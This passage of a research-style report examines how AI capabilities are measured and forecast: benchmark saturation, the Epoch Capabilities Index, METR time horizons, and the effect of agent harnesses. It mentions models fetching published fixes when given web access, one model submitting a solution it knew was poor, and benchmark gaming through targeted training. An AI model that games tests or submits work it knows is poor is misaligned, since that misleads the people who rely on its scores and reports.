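Akhtar and colleagues then looked for features that go with saturation.

| Feature | What the comparison showed |
|---|---|
| Age | 43% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, and 55% of those over five years old. On its own this trend was not statistically significant. |
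| Number of questions | Larger tests were less saturated. |
| Public or private questions | No meaningful difference (52 public, 8 private) |
| Multiple-choice or open-ended answers | No meaningful difference (28 and 31) |
| Questions built from templates | No significant difference |
| English only or several languages | English-only tests were more saturated, but also 16 months older on average. |
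| Who wrote the questions | Expert-written tests were less saturated at comparable ages. |
| Known faults in the data | Tests with known faults were more saturated, but also 21 months older on average. |

In a regression on all the features together, age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors. The effect of the number of questions is partly arithmetic, because the formula includes $n$ and gives a larger test a lower index for the same scores. The finding on private questions surprised many people who build benchmarks, since they usually rely on secrecy to protect against models that have memorized the answers. But the study included only eight private benchmarks, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from secrecy.

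If several models score near 100% on a sound test of a well-defined skill, they may have mastered that skill. A forecaster can then record it as part of the capability frontier and use other tests to track the trend.

### Training towards the test

A score can also rise because developers train on tasks similar to those in the test, even if the test itself hasn't leaked. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, explains how this could happen with METR's chart. The best models of 2025 had time horizons between one and four hours, and METR's suite at the time had only 14 tasks of that length. The topics are public, and most in this range are cybersecurity contests and machine-learning jobs. A company could buy practice tasks on those topics from a data vendor, and one or two extra successes would noticeably raise its model's horizon.

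Companies train models on coding, machine learning and security for their own reasons, and the post does not claim that any of them do so to look better on the chart. Either way, the chart tracks the kind of work on which models improve fastest, so a forecaster who extends it to law or logistics will overestimate progress there.

In a contrasting example from the post, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long, but none of the six between two and four hours. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests. The post's author suspects that Anthropic had avoided training on cybersecurity, which AI companies treated as hazardous in early 2025. If so, that omission partly explains the model's horizon of about an hour.

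The post also argued that METR's logistic curve makes an exponential trend almost automatic, but the replies to this were strong. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replaced the logistic with a different curve and still got an exponential trend. Another commenter estimated each horizon from nearby tasks only, without assuming a curve for the whole range, and got a similar trend with wider intervals. METR's side partly conceded the criticism about the number of tasks. One of the original study's authors listed the small number and limited range of tasks among the main reasons people overrate the chart. METR enlarged the suite the following month, but adding more tasks of the same kinds doesn't address the objection about training.

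Using many benchmarks at once helps more, because a developer can prepare for a few tests much more easily than for 40 that cover different skills.

### Joining tests through shared models

Item response theory can link two tests through the test-takers who sat both, which here are models. Suppose three models have these scores, and that both tests follow the logistic curve with a slope of 1:

| | Test A (easier) | Test B (harder) |
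|---|---|---|
| Model 1, released 2023 | 50% | not run |
| Model 2, released 2024 | 88% | 27% |
| Model 3, released 2025 | not run | 73% |

To give the scale a starting point, we set the difficulty of Test A at 0. Model 1 scores 50% on Test A, so its ability equals the test's difficulty, 0. Model 2 scores 88% on Test A, which is 2 in log-odds, so its ability is 2. Model 2 scores 27% on Test B, which is −1 in log-odds, so Test B's difficulty is 1 higher than Model 2's ability, or 3. Model 3 scores 73% on Test B, which is 1 in log-odds, so its ability is 4.

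Models 1 and 3 never took the same test, but they now have abilities of 0 and 4 on the same scale. The method also predicts that Model 3 would score 98% on Test A and Model 1 would score 5% on Test B. Anyone can check these predictions by running the models on those tests.

Everything hangs on Model 2, and on the assumption that both tests have the same slope. The slope is how fast scores rise with ability. A test whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep slope, and one that mixes easy and hard questions has a shallow slope. If the slope of Test B is unknown, the same four scores fit several histories:

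| Slope of Test B | Difficulty of Test B | Abilities of Models 1, 2 and 3 | Progress from 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0, 2, 6 | speeds up |
| 1 | 3 | 0, 2, 4 | is steady |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0, 2, 3 | slows down |

A second model that takes both tests can show what the slope is. If it scores 73% on Test A, its ability is 1, and it should get 18% on Test B if the slope is 0.5, 12% if it is 1 and 5% if it is 2. With noisy scores, a few more shared models are needed to distinguish these slopes, and they have to score somewhere in the middle on both tests. A shared model that gets 97% or 99% on the older test gives a poor link, because those scores differ by 1.1 in log-odds and a handful of faulty questions could account for the difference. That error would carry over to every newer model on the scale.

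### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this method to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, in a collaboration between Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs, and they left out any model with three or fewer. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

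where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. The fit uses no release dates and no information on training, so a steady rise over time is a result and not an assumption.

Exam boards usually apply item response theory to single questions. Ho and colleagues treated each benchmark as one question with a score between 0% and 100%, because developers often publish only the average. The drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two halves would double its weight without adding any data.

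Epoch AI keeps the result up to date as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which now draws on 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a newer version of the fit, which gives each model a range of plausible values. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, which excludes models tested only on benchmarks far too easy or too hard for them.

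A benchmark's slope strongly affects how long it remains useful. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, have the same difficulty of 145.4 on this scale. A model needs about 13 more points of ECI to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 more on WeirdML. The best models gained about 13 points a year in the data of Ho and colleagues. At that pace, they would take about one year to cross that range on ARC-AGI and nearly three on WeirdML.

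In the study's original units, the frontier rose by 0.55 a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. When Ho and colleagues allowed one change of pace, the best fit placed the change in April 2024, with a rise of 0.35 a year before and 0.69 after. The later rate is 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of the doubling they had chosen as their threshold for an acceleration.

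Ho and colleagues tested the procedure's reliability on simulated data. It usually detected a true doubling within two or three months, but it also indicated an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that contained none. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for closer study.

Ho and colleagues tested the index as a forecasting tool by extending the trend as of September 2024 for a year. The forecast was slightly too low. Every model that advanced the frontier after that date was a reasoning model, and no trend drawn from earlier models could include that effect, so they had chosen the date as close to a worst case. It is still a single test over one year. Small errors on this scale also become larger when converted to task length, since an error of 0.1 units changes the matching time horizon by about 45%.

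A single number per model leaves out specialization. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its general index predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. A forecast of coding ability based on the general index would therefore be too low for one company and too high for another.

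### Yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency

The index also allows an estimate of how much progress comes from better methods and how much from more computing power. Ho and colleagues wrote

$$C=k\ln F+b$$

where $F$ is the number of calculations used to train a model, $k$ is the gain in capability for each unit of $\ln F$, and $b$ stands for the quality of the training methods and data. If methods improve by $\Delta b$ in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with $e^{\Delta b/k}$ times less computing power.

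Estimating $k$ requires models that differ in computing power but not in method. Three generations of Meta's Llama models were suitable because each includes several sizes built with the same recipe. The average $k$ was 0.168. Among frontier models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing power needed for a given capability fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about six, each year.

The factor of six is very uncertain. The first two Llama generations imply factors of five and four, but the third implies 20. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1 to 50 and say they can't explain why the third generation differs.

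With computing power held fixed, better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the observed 0.55. On this estimate, progress would continue at about half speed if the supply of chips stopped growing. However, the range of 0.1 to 0.5 units a year includes both almost no slowdown and a very large one.

### From capability to human time

An index value of 150 doesn't tell anyone which tasks a model can do. Ho and colleagues therefore converted capability into METR's 50% time horizon. They fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models that METR had measured, then predicted the rest. The fit on the remaining models had an $R^2$ of 0.85, meaning that it accounted for 85% of the variation. Most single benchmarks did worse, with a median of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data. The formula, with $h$ in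 minutes, is

$$h=e^{3.69\,C-4.58}$$

GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, which gives about three hours. METR's two suites gave 138 and 214 minutes.

Epoch AI offers a simpler rule. When it launched the index, a gain of five ECI points went with roughly one doubling of the horizon. The rule follows from the formula. One doubling needs $\ln 2/3.69$, or 0.19 units, and the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to 0.84 units, so a doubling takes about 4.5 points. Epoch AI does not specify a success rate for the rule. The rule works equally well for the 80% horizon if success falls off with task length at the same rate for every system, because the 80% horizon is then a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon.

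The rule is only approximate for any single pair of models. ECI rose 5.75 points from o3 to GPT-5, so the horizon should have grown 2.2-fold, but it grew 1.8-fold on METR's newer suite. The difference is well within METR's margin of error. Both models predate the horizons of 12 hours or more that METR measured in 2026, so this comparison doesn't show whether five points still correspond to a doubling at 40 hours.

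Ho and colleagues extended the trend to forecast a capability of 4.4 in October 2028, which they used the formula to translate into a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. These seem to be weeks of 168 hours. By the formula, 4.4 units is about 1,900 hours of human work, or close to a working year. The date is near the one that METR's 3.6-month doubling time gives, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the conversion was based on METR's measurements.

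*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) addressed the same problem by using models' successes and failures on individual tasks to estimate a difficulty and slope for each task. For METR's original 170 tasks, difficulty rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of human time ($R^2$ of 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. *BRIDGE* then used this line to estimate human times for tasks that nobody had timed. For example, if a task is as difficult for models as a METR task that takes people an hour, its estimated human time is also an hour.

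Two benchmarks with human times allowed a check:

- SWE-bench Verified sorts its bugs into four bands, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. The estimates rose from band to band, and they matched the bands better than the guesses of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which had read the task descriptions.
- Cybench, a set of cybersecurity contest problems, records how long the first human solver took. BRIDGE came within a factor of two for 92% of the problems, although the $R^2$ was only 0.45. The check left out every problem that no model had solved, which are the ones that matter most at the frontier.

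Liu and colleagues also ran MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, and GDPval, a set of professional tasks, but had no comparable human times for either.

Liu and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled about every six months across all the benchmarks except Cybench, and they present this as independent confirmation of METR's trend. Their result doesn't rely on METR's human times for the newer benchmarks, but it still relies on METR's tasks for the conversion to minutes. The horizon estimates themselves agree less well than their growth rates. BRIDGE ranked Claude Opus 4.5 first and put the best model's horizon at about two hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was about five hours, and the lower end of its interval on the newer suite was 2.8 hours. Different mixes of tasks could explain the gap, as could the limit of 1,000 steps per attempt and the plain harness in Liu and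 colleagues' own runs.

BRIDGE is most useful where timing people is too expensive. Its straight-line fit has the same two weaknesses as METR's. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch among short tasks, and the fit is untested beyond the longest timed tasks.

### The objection about units

The ECI has risen roughly linearly, while METR's horizon has risen exponentially. The essay *General capability* (Lewis, August 2026) argues that the two trends show the same progress on different vertical axes, and that neither axis has equal-sized units. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at 10 degrees as at 30, but nobody has shown that five ECI points, or an extra hour of horizon, is the same amount of improvement at the bottom of the scale as at the top. Until someone does, a trend that looks exponential or accelerating may reflect the scale more than how the AI is improving.

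METR's time horizon estimate was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in the figures Lewis uses, and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If minutes measured capability in equal units, this step would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. Almost nobody believes that, so most people count doublings instead, and the step is 1.3 doublings. Within each period, the share of METR's tasks that models solve has risen roughly in a straight line, by about 6 percentage points per doubling. Lewis suggests that the exponential trend comes from how long tasks take people. The time a person needs seems to grow exponentially with the gap between a task's difficulty and the person's skill, so steady gains in AI ability would appear as exponential gains when measured in human time.

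The ECI takes its units from the logistic curve instead of using minutes. On every benchmark, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as the same gain as a rise from 50% to 73%. Other S-shaped curves can fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. A version that doesn't assume a common curve shape preserves the order of the models but not the distances between them.

Lewis adds that people design benchmarks for the models they expect to test. Many benchmarks since 2024 cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and they appeared just as developers began to train models for these skills. Adding them to the index may have shifted what it measures towards the strengths of the newest models. The newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones, which fits this account. METR's suite has a similar change in content. Roughly the easiest quarter of its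 tasks are single-step and most of the rest are longer projects, and the trend bends upward at about the point where models move from the first group to the second. The same artifact could then explain the 2024 acceleration in both measures. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, showed no acceleration. Lewis calls the case far from conclusive, and WeirdML's early record is too short to settle it.

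The builders of these indexes have a good answer to part of this criticism, which is that the order of the models hardly depends on the units. Lewis accepts that a higher score is evidence of a better model, and finds a correlation of about 0.97 between models' ECI scores and their simple ranks.

Predicted scores don't depend on the units either. If the abilities of the three example models were replaced with different numbers in the same order, and the curves were redrawn to match, Model 3 would still have a predicted score of 98% on Test A. Similarly, on real benchmarks, a model 13 points above GPT-5, which is about a year of progress, should score about 98% on ARC-AGI and 80% on WeirdML, however one interprets a point. Among benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fit of Ho and colleagues had an average $R^2$ of 0.81 between predicted and actual scores. That figure comes largely from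 scores already used in the fit, so the 0.85 for predicting held-out time horizons is better evidence.

Units matter once a forecaster extends a trend. Models 1, 2 and 3 had abilities of 0, 2 and 4, so adding the latest gain again gives 6 for 2026. Another forecaster could just as validly write the abilities as powers of two, 1, 4 and 16. Adding the latest gain of 12 then gives 28, which is only 4.8 on the first scale. On a new test of difficulty 5, the first forecaster expects a score of 73% and the second expects 45%.

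Past data can help a forecaster choose between these scales, since no theory of intelligence is available to do so. The forecaster can check on which scale earlier progress was steadiest, and how well a straight line on that scale would have predicted later models. METR's time horizons do much better on this test as logarithms than as minutes. The ECI has passed it about once, with a prediction that was slightly off. This is enough to forecast scores and task lengths without knowing how much "better" one model is than another.

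It does less for claims of acceleration, such as the change of pace in 2024 or the steeper slope of Anthropic's internal index since October 2025, which compare the size of gains at two places on the scale. These claims are stronger if the acceleration also appears on a fixed set of tasks that old and new models have all attempted, or in a measure with its own units, such as the cost of finishing a given job. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, another forum post, recommends checking a chart's units first and following specific milestones instead of one overall number. A forecast that names a benchmark, a score and a date already follows a specific milestone, and the index can then be used to estimate the score.

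## Experiments that change the harness or tools and keep the model

METR's time horizons and the ECI rank models, but every score behind them comes from a model running in a harness. If harnesses improve alongside models, a forecaster who credits the whole trend to the models will misjudge how much the next model adds. To separate the effects of model and harness, researchers run one model on the same tasks in several harnesses. Well-built harnesses usually differ by only a few percentage points in success rate, but some combinations of model and harness differ by 25 points or more.

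### How the comparison works

A fair comparison changes only the harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026) keeps the tasks, model version, serving software, context window and deadline the same. Internet access can also distort the comparison. In early runs with web access for *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), Liu and Han found that 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix, so they discarded those runs and blocked the network.

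Chance also affects the score, because a model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. The score of model $m$ in harness $h$ on run $r$ can be written as

$$Y_{mhr}=\mu+a_m+b_h+c_{mh}+\varepsilon_{mhr}$$

where $\mu$ is the average score, $a_m$ is the model's advantage, $b_h$ is the harness's advantage across all models, $c_{mh}$ is the extra gain or loss from this particular pairing, and $\varepsilon_{mhr}$ is the luck of one run. Running one model once in each of two harnesses gives a difference that mixes $b$, $c$ and $\varepsilon$. Rerunning the same pairing shows how large $\varepsilon$ is, and testing several models separates $b$ from $c$.

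The harnesses in these experiments range from very simple loops to commercial products:

- *ReAct* is a simple action loop. The model takes an action, reads the result and repeats. *mini-SWE-agent* is similarly bare. It offers only a command line, and an attempt ends if the conversation grows too long for the model.
- *Triframe*, one of METR's own harnesses, adds advisers and raters. Before each action, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several copies propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The harness carries out only the top-rated action.
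- *Codex* and *Claude Code* are loops with much longer instructions, such as keeping a to-do list on long tasks. Claude Code can also start helper agents to search the code or plan the next steps. OpenAI and Anthropic have tuned these products for their own models.

### METR's test of its own harnesses

METR takes most of its measurements in ReAct or Triframe, and many people suspected that models would do better in Claude Code and Codex. METR already had time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. In February 2026, it tested the suspicion by measuring Opus 4.5 again in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. It then recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of the data.

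Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, about what two equally good harnesses would produce. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors METR's harness but isn't statistically significant. Preliminary measurements had suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, and that GPT-5 does better in Triframe, so each commercial product was compared with the better of METR's two harnesses for its model.

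METR gave Opus 4.5 a limit of 8 million tokens per attempt, and Claude Code's results had not clearly levelled off at that limit. A second measurement with 32 million tokens barely changed the horizon. METR also cautions that GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model made for Codex, might do better there, although METR doubts that it would double the horizon. METR's adaptations of the two products were also rough, and extra instructions not to give up early might have helped moderately.

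The test could easily have missed a moderate difference. On the suite METR used, the 95% interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from about 3 to 12 hours, and METR (2026) says error bars for comparisons between models are only a bit smaller. The test probably would not have detected a harness that lengthened the horizon by a quarter, which is equal to about a month of progress at the recent pace.

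In April 2026, critics argued online that METR's chart had understated the best systems since mid-2025. Programmers had noticed a dramatic improvement in coding agents that year, and the critics credited much of it to Claude Code and Codex. They corrected their post after a reader pointed out that they had overlooked METR's comparison, though they found its result surprising.

The programmers and METR could both be right, because they were describing different environments. People mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check the work as it goes, whereas METR's tasks run without a user. METR saw signs of this mismatch in its transcripts. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, though there was no user to respond. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan, found that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR's result is good evidence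 that its chart doesn't greatly understate these two models' autonomous work, but we can learn little from it about how much a harness helps a programmer who supervises the model.

### Success rates and costs across established harnesses

METR tested two models. Liu and Han ran seven in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source coding program, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, outcomes differed between two runs of the same model and harness on a median of 13% of tasks. They also differed on 13% when only the harness changed, and on 26% when only the model changed.

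Four of the models also attempted most of the easier tasks. On these, success rates with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. Claude Code starts every step with about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, and mini-SWE-agent with about 800, so the extra text made almost no difference to the success rate.

Without reruns, Liu and Han could have reported an effect that wasn't there. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another on the first run. On the second, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, which was statistically significant on its own. Over both runs, the lead was 1.8 points and no longer significant. They calculate that a 445-task test detects a 5-point difference about 80% of the time, while a 45-task test detects even a 13-point difference only about half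 the time.

Some pairings did differ by more than chance would explain. With the small open model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. Each harness limits the length of a single response, and when a response hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue but OpenCode did not. Hitting the limit ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts, 33 of which failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode instead led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points.

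*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports similar results for long AI research tasks. Three models each worked in Claude Code, their developer's own harness and OpenCode. A model's best score in three attempts differed by at most 0.035 between harnesses, and the order of the models never changed. Average scores varied more, by up to 0.055 for Kimi K2.7-Code, so the choice of harness mattered less when the system had several tries.

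Harnesses can differ far more in token use than in success rate. Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses for their ICML workshop paper, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*. They used 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro and allowed 15 minutes per attempt.

| | Goose | OpenCode | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48% | 50% | 50% |
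| Tasks solved, MiniMax M2.5 | 38% | 46% | 46% |
| Tokens per solved task, Qwen 3.6 Plus | 28,000 | 1,148,000 | 841,000 |
| Tokens per solved task, MiniMax M2.5 | 37,000 | 1,547,000 | 843,000 |

Success rates differed by at most 8 points, and with 50 tasks even that gap could be due to chance (95% interval from 0 to 18). With both models, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

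The factor of 40 is probably too high. Goose's figures imply about 750 tokens per step with Qwen 3.6 Plus, which is less than the opening text alone in mini-SWE-agent. A model has to receive the earlier conversation again at every step, so Goose's count probably leaves out repeated text that OpenCode and OpenHands include. Vats and Golev consider the ratio robust, but they name differences in token accounting as one likely cause. OpenCode and OpenHands report tokens in the same way, and the gap between them is 1.4-fold for one model and 1.8-fold for the other.

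The cost difference between harnesses also depends on the model. Liu and Han found that the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. If a forecast has a spending cap, a gap as large as the one for GLM-5.3-Flash could lead a system to meet the forecast in one harness and miss it in another, even if it would solve the same tasks in both given enough money.

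### Whether model and harness abilities add up

Ge and colleagues predict success by adding a model's ability to a harness's ability, which amounts to setting $c_{mh}$ to zero. They tried seven other ways of combining the two on SWE-bench Verified, including one that let some models be more sensitive to harnesses than others. None did better than the sum. They also gave every pairing its own ability, which would have improved predictions if models and harnesses interacted. On the two benchmarks with several harnesses, this improved the ranking of successes above failures by at most 0.1 percentage points.

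This is only weak evidence that interactions are absent. Adding the two abilities ranked a random success above a random failure 93.9% of the time, and using only the higher one did so 93.7%. These very different formulas score almost the same, so the measure depends mostly on how hard each task is and could miss a large interaction in a few pairings.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested for interactions directly, by running five models in four harnesses on three benchmarks. On 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, two of the models reacted in opposite ways to a switch from OpenHands to a leaner harness called PI:

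| | Solved in OpenHands | Solved in PI | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 of 63 | 19 of 63 | −1.13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 of 63 | 38 of 63 | +0.45 |

If the abilities simply added up, both models would change by the same amount. The changes differ by 1.58, while the typical chance error with this many tasks is about 0.5. This is the most striking of many comparisons in the study, but chance is still unlikely to explain all of the difference. The ranking also reverses, with Claude leading by 8 points in OpenHands and trailing by 30 in PI.

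The transcripts contain a possible explanation. PI sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 PI runs, across all the models and two benchmarks, got stuck on a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on most commands, so it had less need for a default. OpenHands stops a run after repeated identical errors, which ended 55 runs. Of these, 48 used Kimi K3, which kept leaving out a required part of its edit command.

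A developer's own harness was not always the best one for its model. Claude Opus 5 scored highest with Claude Code on two of the three benchmarks, but GPT-6 Astra scored 2 to 5 points higher with another harness than with Codex on all three. Li and colleagues ran each pairing only once, so gaps of that size could be noise.

Other studies have found similar reversals. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, ran several models on CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks that require reproducing published research from its code and data. In the CORE-Agent harness, Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 and GPT-5.4 solved 20. In Codex, GPT-5.4 solved 37. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the harness can also reverse rankings on other benchmarks.

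*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how closely rankings of the same models agree across harnesses, and finds that this depends on the benchmark. Agreement was 0.85 on an earlier version of CORE-Bench and 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, a set of web tasks, although the interval for the latter runs from almost 0 to 0.58.

The frontier consists of the best systems, so a forecaster may want to test a model in several harnesses and keep the highest score, but that score is biased upward. Suppose five equally good harnesses are each run once on 63 tasks, and a rerun changes 13% of outcomes, as in Liu and Han's data. The highest score will be about 4 points above the true rate through luck alone. Rerunning the top-scoring harness gives an unbiased score.

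### Gaps on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards show much larger gaps between harnesses than most controlled experiments do. Donahue (2026), in *The Harness Moves the Score*, collected 64 cases in which one model appeared on a leaderboard in two harnesses. The median gap was 15.6 points. The largest was 48 points, on a short version of SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI's o4-mini scored 6% in a general-purpose harness and 54% in SWE-Agent, a harness built for such tasks.

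Some of this comes from how Donahue chose the cases. For the SWE-bench entries outside the Princeton leaderboard, Donahue compared each model's lowest-scoring system with its highest. Each case is also a single pair of scores without reruns.

Donahue argues that gaps are large when a purpose-built harness competes with a generic one, and small when designs have matured. The purpose-built harness won 34 of 36 such comparisons with a generic one. Many of the generic entries come from one harness on a Princeton leaderboard. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes that harness as using the same general tools and prompts on every benchmark. On Online Mind2Web, where most developers have settled on a few designs, the median gap was only 8 points.

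CORE-Bench is a difficult case for this explanation. The leaderboard's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists the model at 33% in the generic harness and 42% in CORE-Agent, and the page *Claude Code* lists it at 78%. The model therefore scored 36 points lower in CORE-Agent, which was built for this benchmark, than in Claude Code, a general coding product. Donahue counts CORE-Agent as purpose-built in one comparison and as generic in another, so the explanation can fit either result.

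Faulty tasks also contributed to the gap. Nadgir and colleagues found errors in 15 of the benchmark's 45 tasks and shortcuts to the answer in 20. On the corrected version, Opus 4.5 scored 82% in CORE-Agent and 90% in Claude Code, so the gap fell from 36 points to 8. The whole drop can't be attributed to the corrections, because the set of tasks also changed.

Gaps between established harnesses can also be large. Li and colleagues found a 27-point gap between OpenHands and PI with Claude Opus 5. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compares seven harnesses on coding tasks, averaging three runs per pairing, and reports a 24-point gap with Qwen 3.6-flash. The adapter that connects a harness to the benchmark can matter as much as the harness. Liu and Han point out that one harness in that study scored 19% with a minimal adapter and 73% with a full one.

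Another explanation, which fits more of these results, is that a harness loses many points when it blocks something the task requires and the model doesn't work around the obstacle. The obstacle can be a command that hangs, a response cut off halfway, or a poor connection to the benchmark. Developers of established harnesses have removed many such obstacles, so these harnesses usually score alike on familiar work such as bug fixing. A new model or a new kind of task can expose another obstacle. This would explain why Liu and Han found mostly small gaps on SWE-bench while Li and colleagues found large ones on Terminal-Bench 4, where a task may take up to eight hours.

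### Adding or removing single tools

The value of a tool likewise depends on whether the model has another way to do the same thing. Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code and, in a separate test, its command line. In both tests, the number of tasks Claude Opus 5 solved stayed within one of its usual 35 or 36 out of 45. A model without editing tools can still change files from the command line, and being able to run code added only about one point on SWE-bench bugs in Lin and colleagues' experiment. Losing the Lean proof checker reduced performance far more in Arnal and colleagues' experiment because they removed both routes to it.

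Some tools make up for a limit in the model. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which software that trims and reorganizes the conversation nearly doubled a small model's score when the model could take in only 20,000 tokens at a time. Such gains should be smaller for models that can take in more text.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested whether extra planning and checking steps help on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace preregistered predictions, then ran five models in ReAct, in a harness with separate planner, actor and rater roles, and in one that writes a full plan before acting. Claude Opus 4.7 showed the largest gap, with the structured harnesses 28 points ahead of ReAct on the harder questions. That figure excludes attempts spoiled by a software defect, and counting them as failures reduces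 the gap to 14 points. The ReAct version also had different web tools from the others, so the gap can't be attributed to the planning steps alone.

AI systems can also improve the harness themselves, which would let harnesses advance without human engineers. *Claw-SWE-Bench* tests Meta-Harness, a method that automatically revises a harness using feedback from test results. Meta-Harness revised the harness on the same tasks used to score it, as in its original experiments, and the paper warns that the gains aren't evidence of superiority over other harnesses. A clean test would revise the harness on one set of tasks and score it on another.

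Human developers have not made steady gains either. Liu and Han cite a study that held the model fixed across 35 consecutive releases of one harness and found no significant improvement, though token use nearly doubled. In their own test, the number of tasks solved by a year-old release of Claude Code and by the current release differed by at most one.

### The elicitation gap and equivalent training compute

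Elicitation means using prompting, tools, harness and budget to get a model's best performance. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured performance and what it could do with better elicitation. Starace cites an estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62% with much more, a difference of 1.2 in log-odds.

According to Starace, METR's original study treats its time horizons as reasonable lower bounds for this reason. METR's researchers spent two to three weeks of engineering time adapting harnesses to two of the models, and less on the others. Uneven effort can change the slope of a trend. If researchers elicit new models' capabilities more thoroughly than old ones', progress looks faster than it was.

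In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit for such gains, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computing power used in training to get the same improvement without the new tool or harness. The formula of Ho and colleagues from the previous section allows a rough calculation. If a harness adds $\Delta\ell$ to the log-odds on a benchmark with slope $\alpha_b$, it is worth $\Delta\ell/\alpha_b$ units of capability, and the equivalent factor is

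$$e^{\Delta\ell/(\alpha_b k)},\qquad k\approx 0.168$$

If a harness raises a score from 50% to 62%, the gain is 0.5 in log-odds. On WeirdML, with a slope of about 1.9, that gain is equivalent to about five times as much training compute. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of about 5.1, it is equivalent to only 1.8 times as much. The compute equivalent therefore depends heavily on the benchmark, and the large uncertainty in $k$ makes it uncertain too.

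The 2026 experiments described above measure gains in points, tokens or money, not in training compute. Developers don't disclose the training compute of many models, as Ge and colleagues note, so few researchers could convert these gains into training compute for frontier systems.

### Gains between models, and whether they fade

A better harness can raise benchmark scores without a new model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared the strongest model in a simple ReAct loop with the strongest model in the best available harness on SWE-bench. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better harness raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, each new model in the simple loop scored below the previous generation's best system. On CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 78% when an outside researcher submitted a version that used Claude Code. After correcting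 some grading errors by hand, the leaderboard's maintainers declared on the *CORE-Bench Hard* page that the benchmark was solved.

Such gains seem to come in occasional jumps, when someone finds and removes an obstacle. The 35 releases without improvement and the year-old version of Claude Code suggest that routine updates add little on familiar tasks. A forecaster should therefore expect better harnesses to help more on a new type of task than on a familiar one like bug fixing, because few people have looked for the obstacles in the new one.

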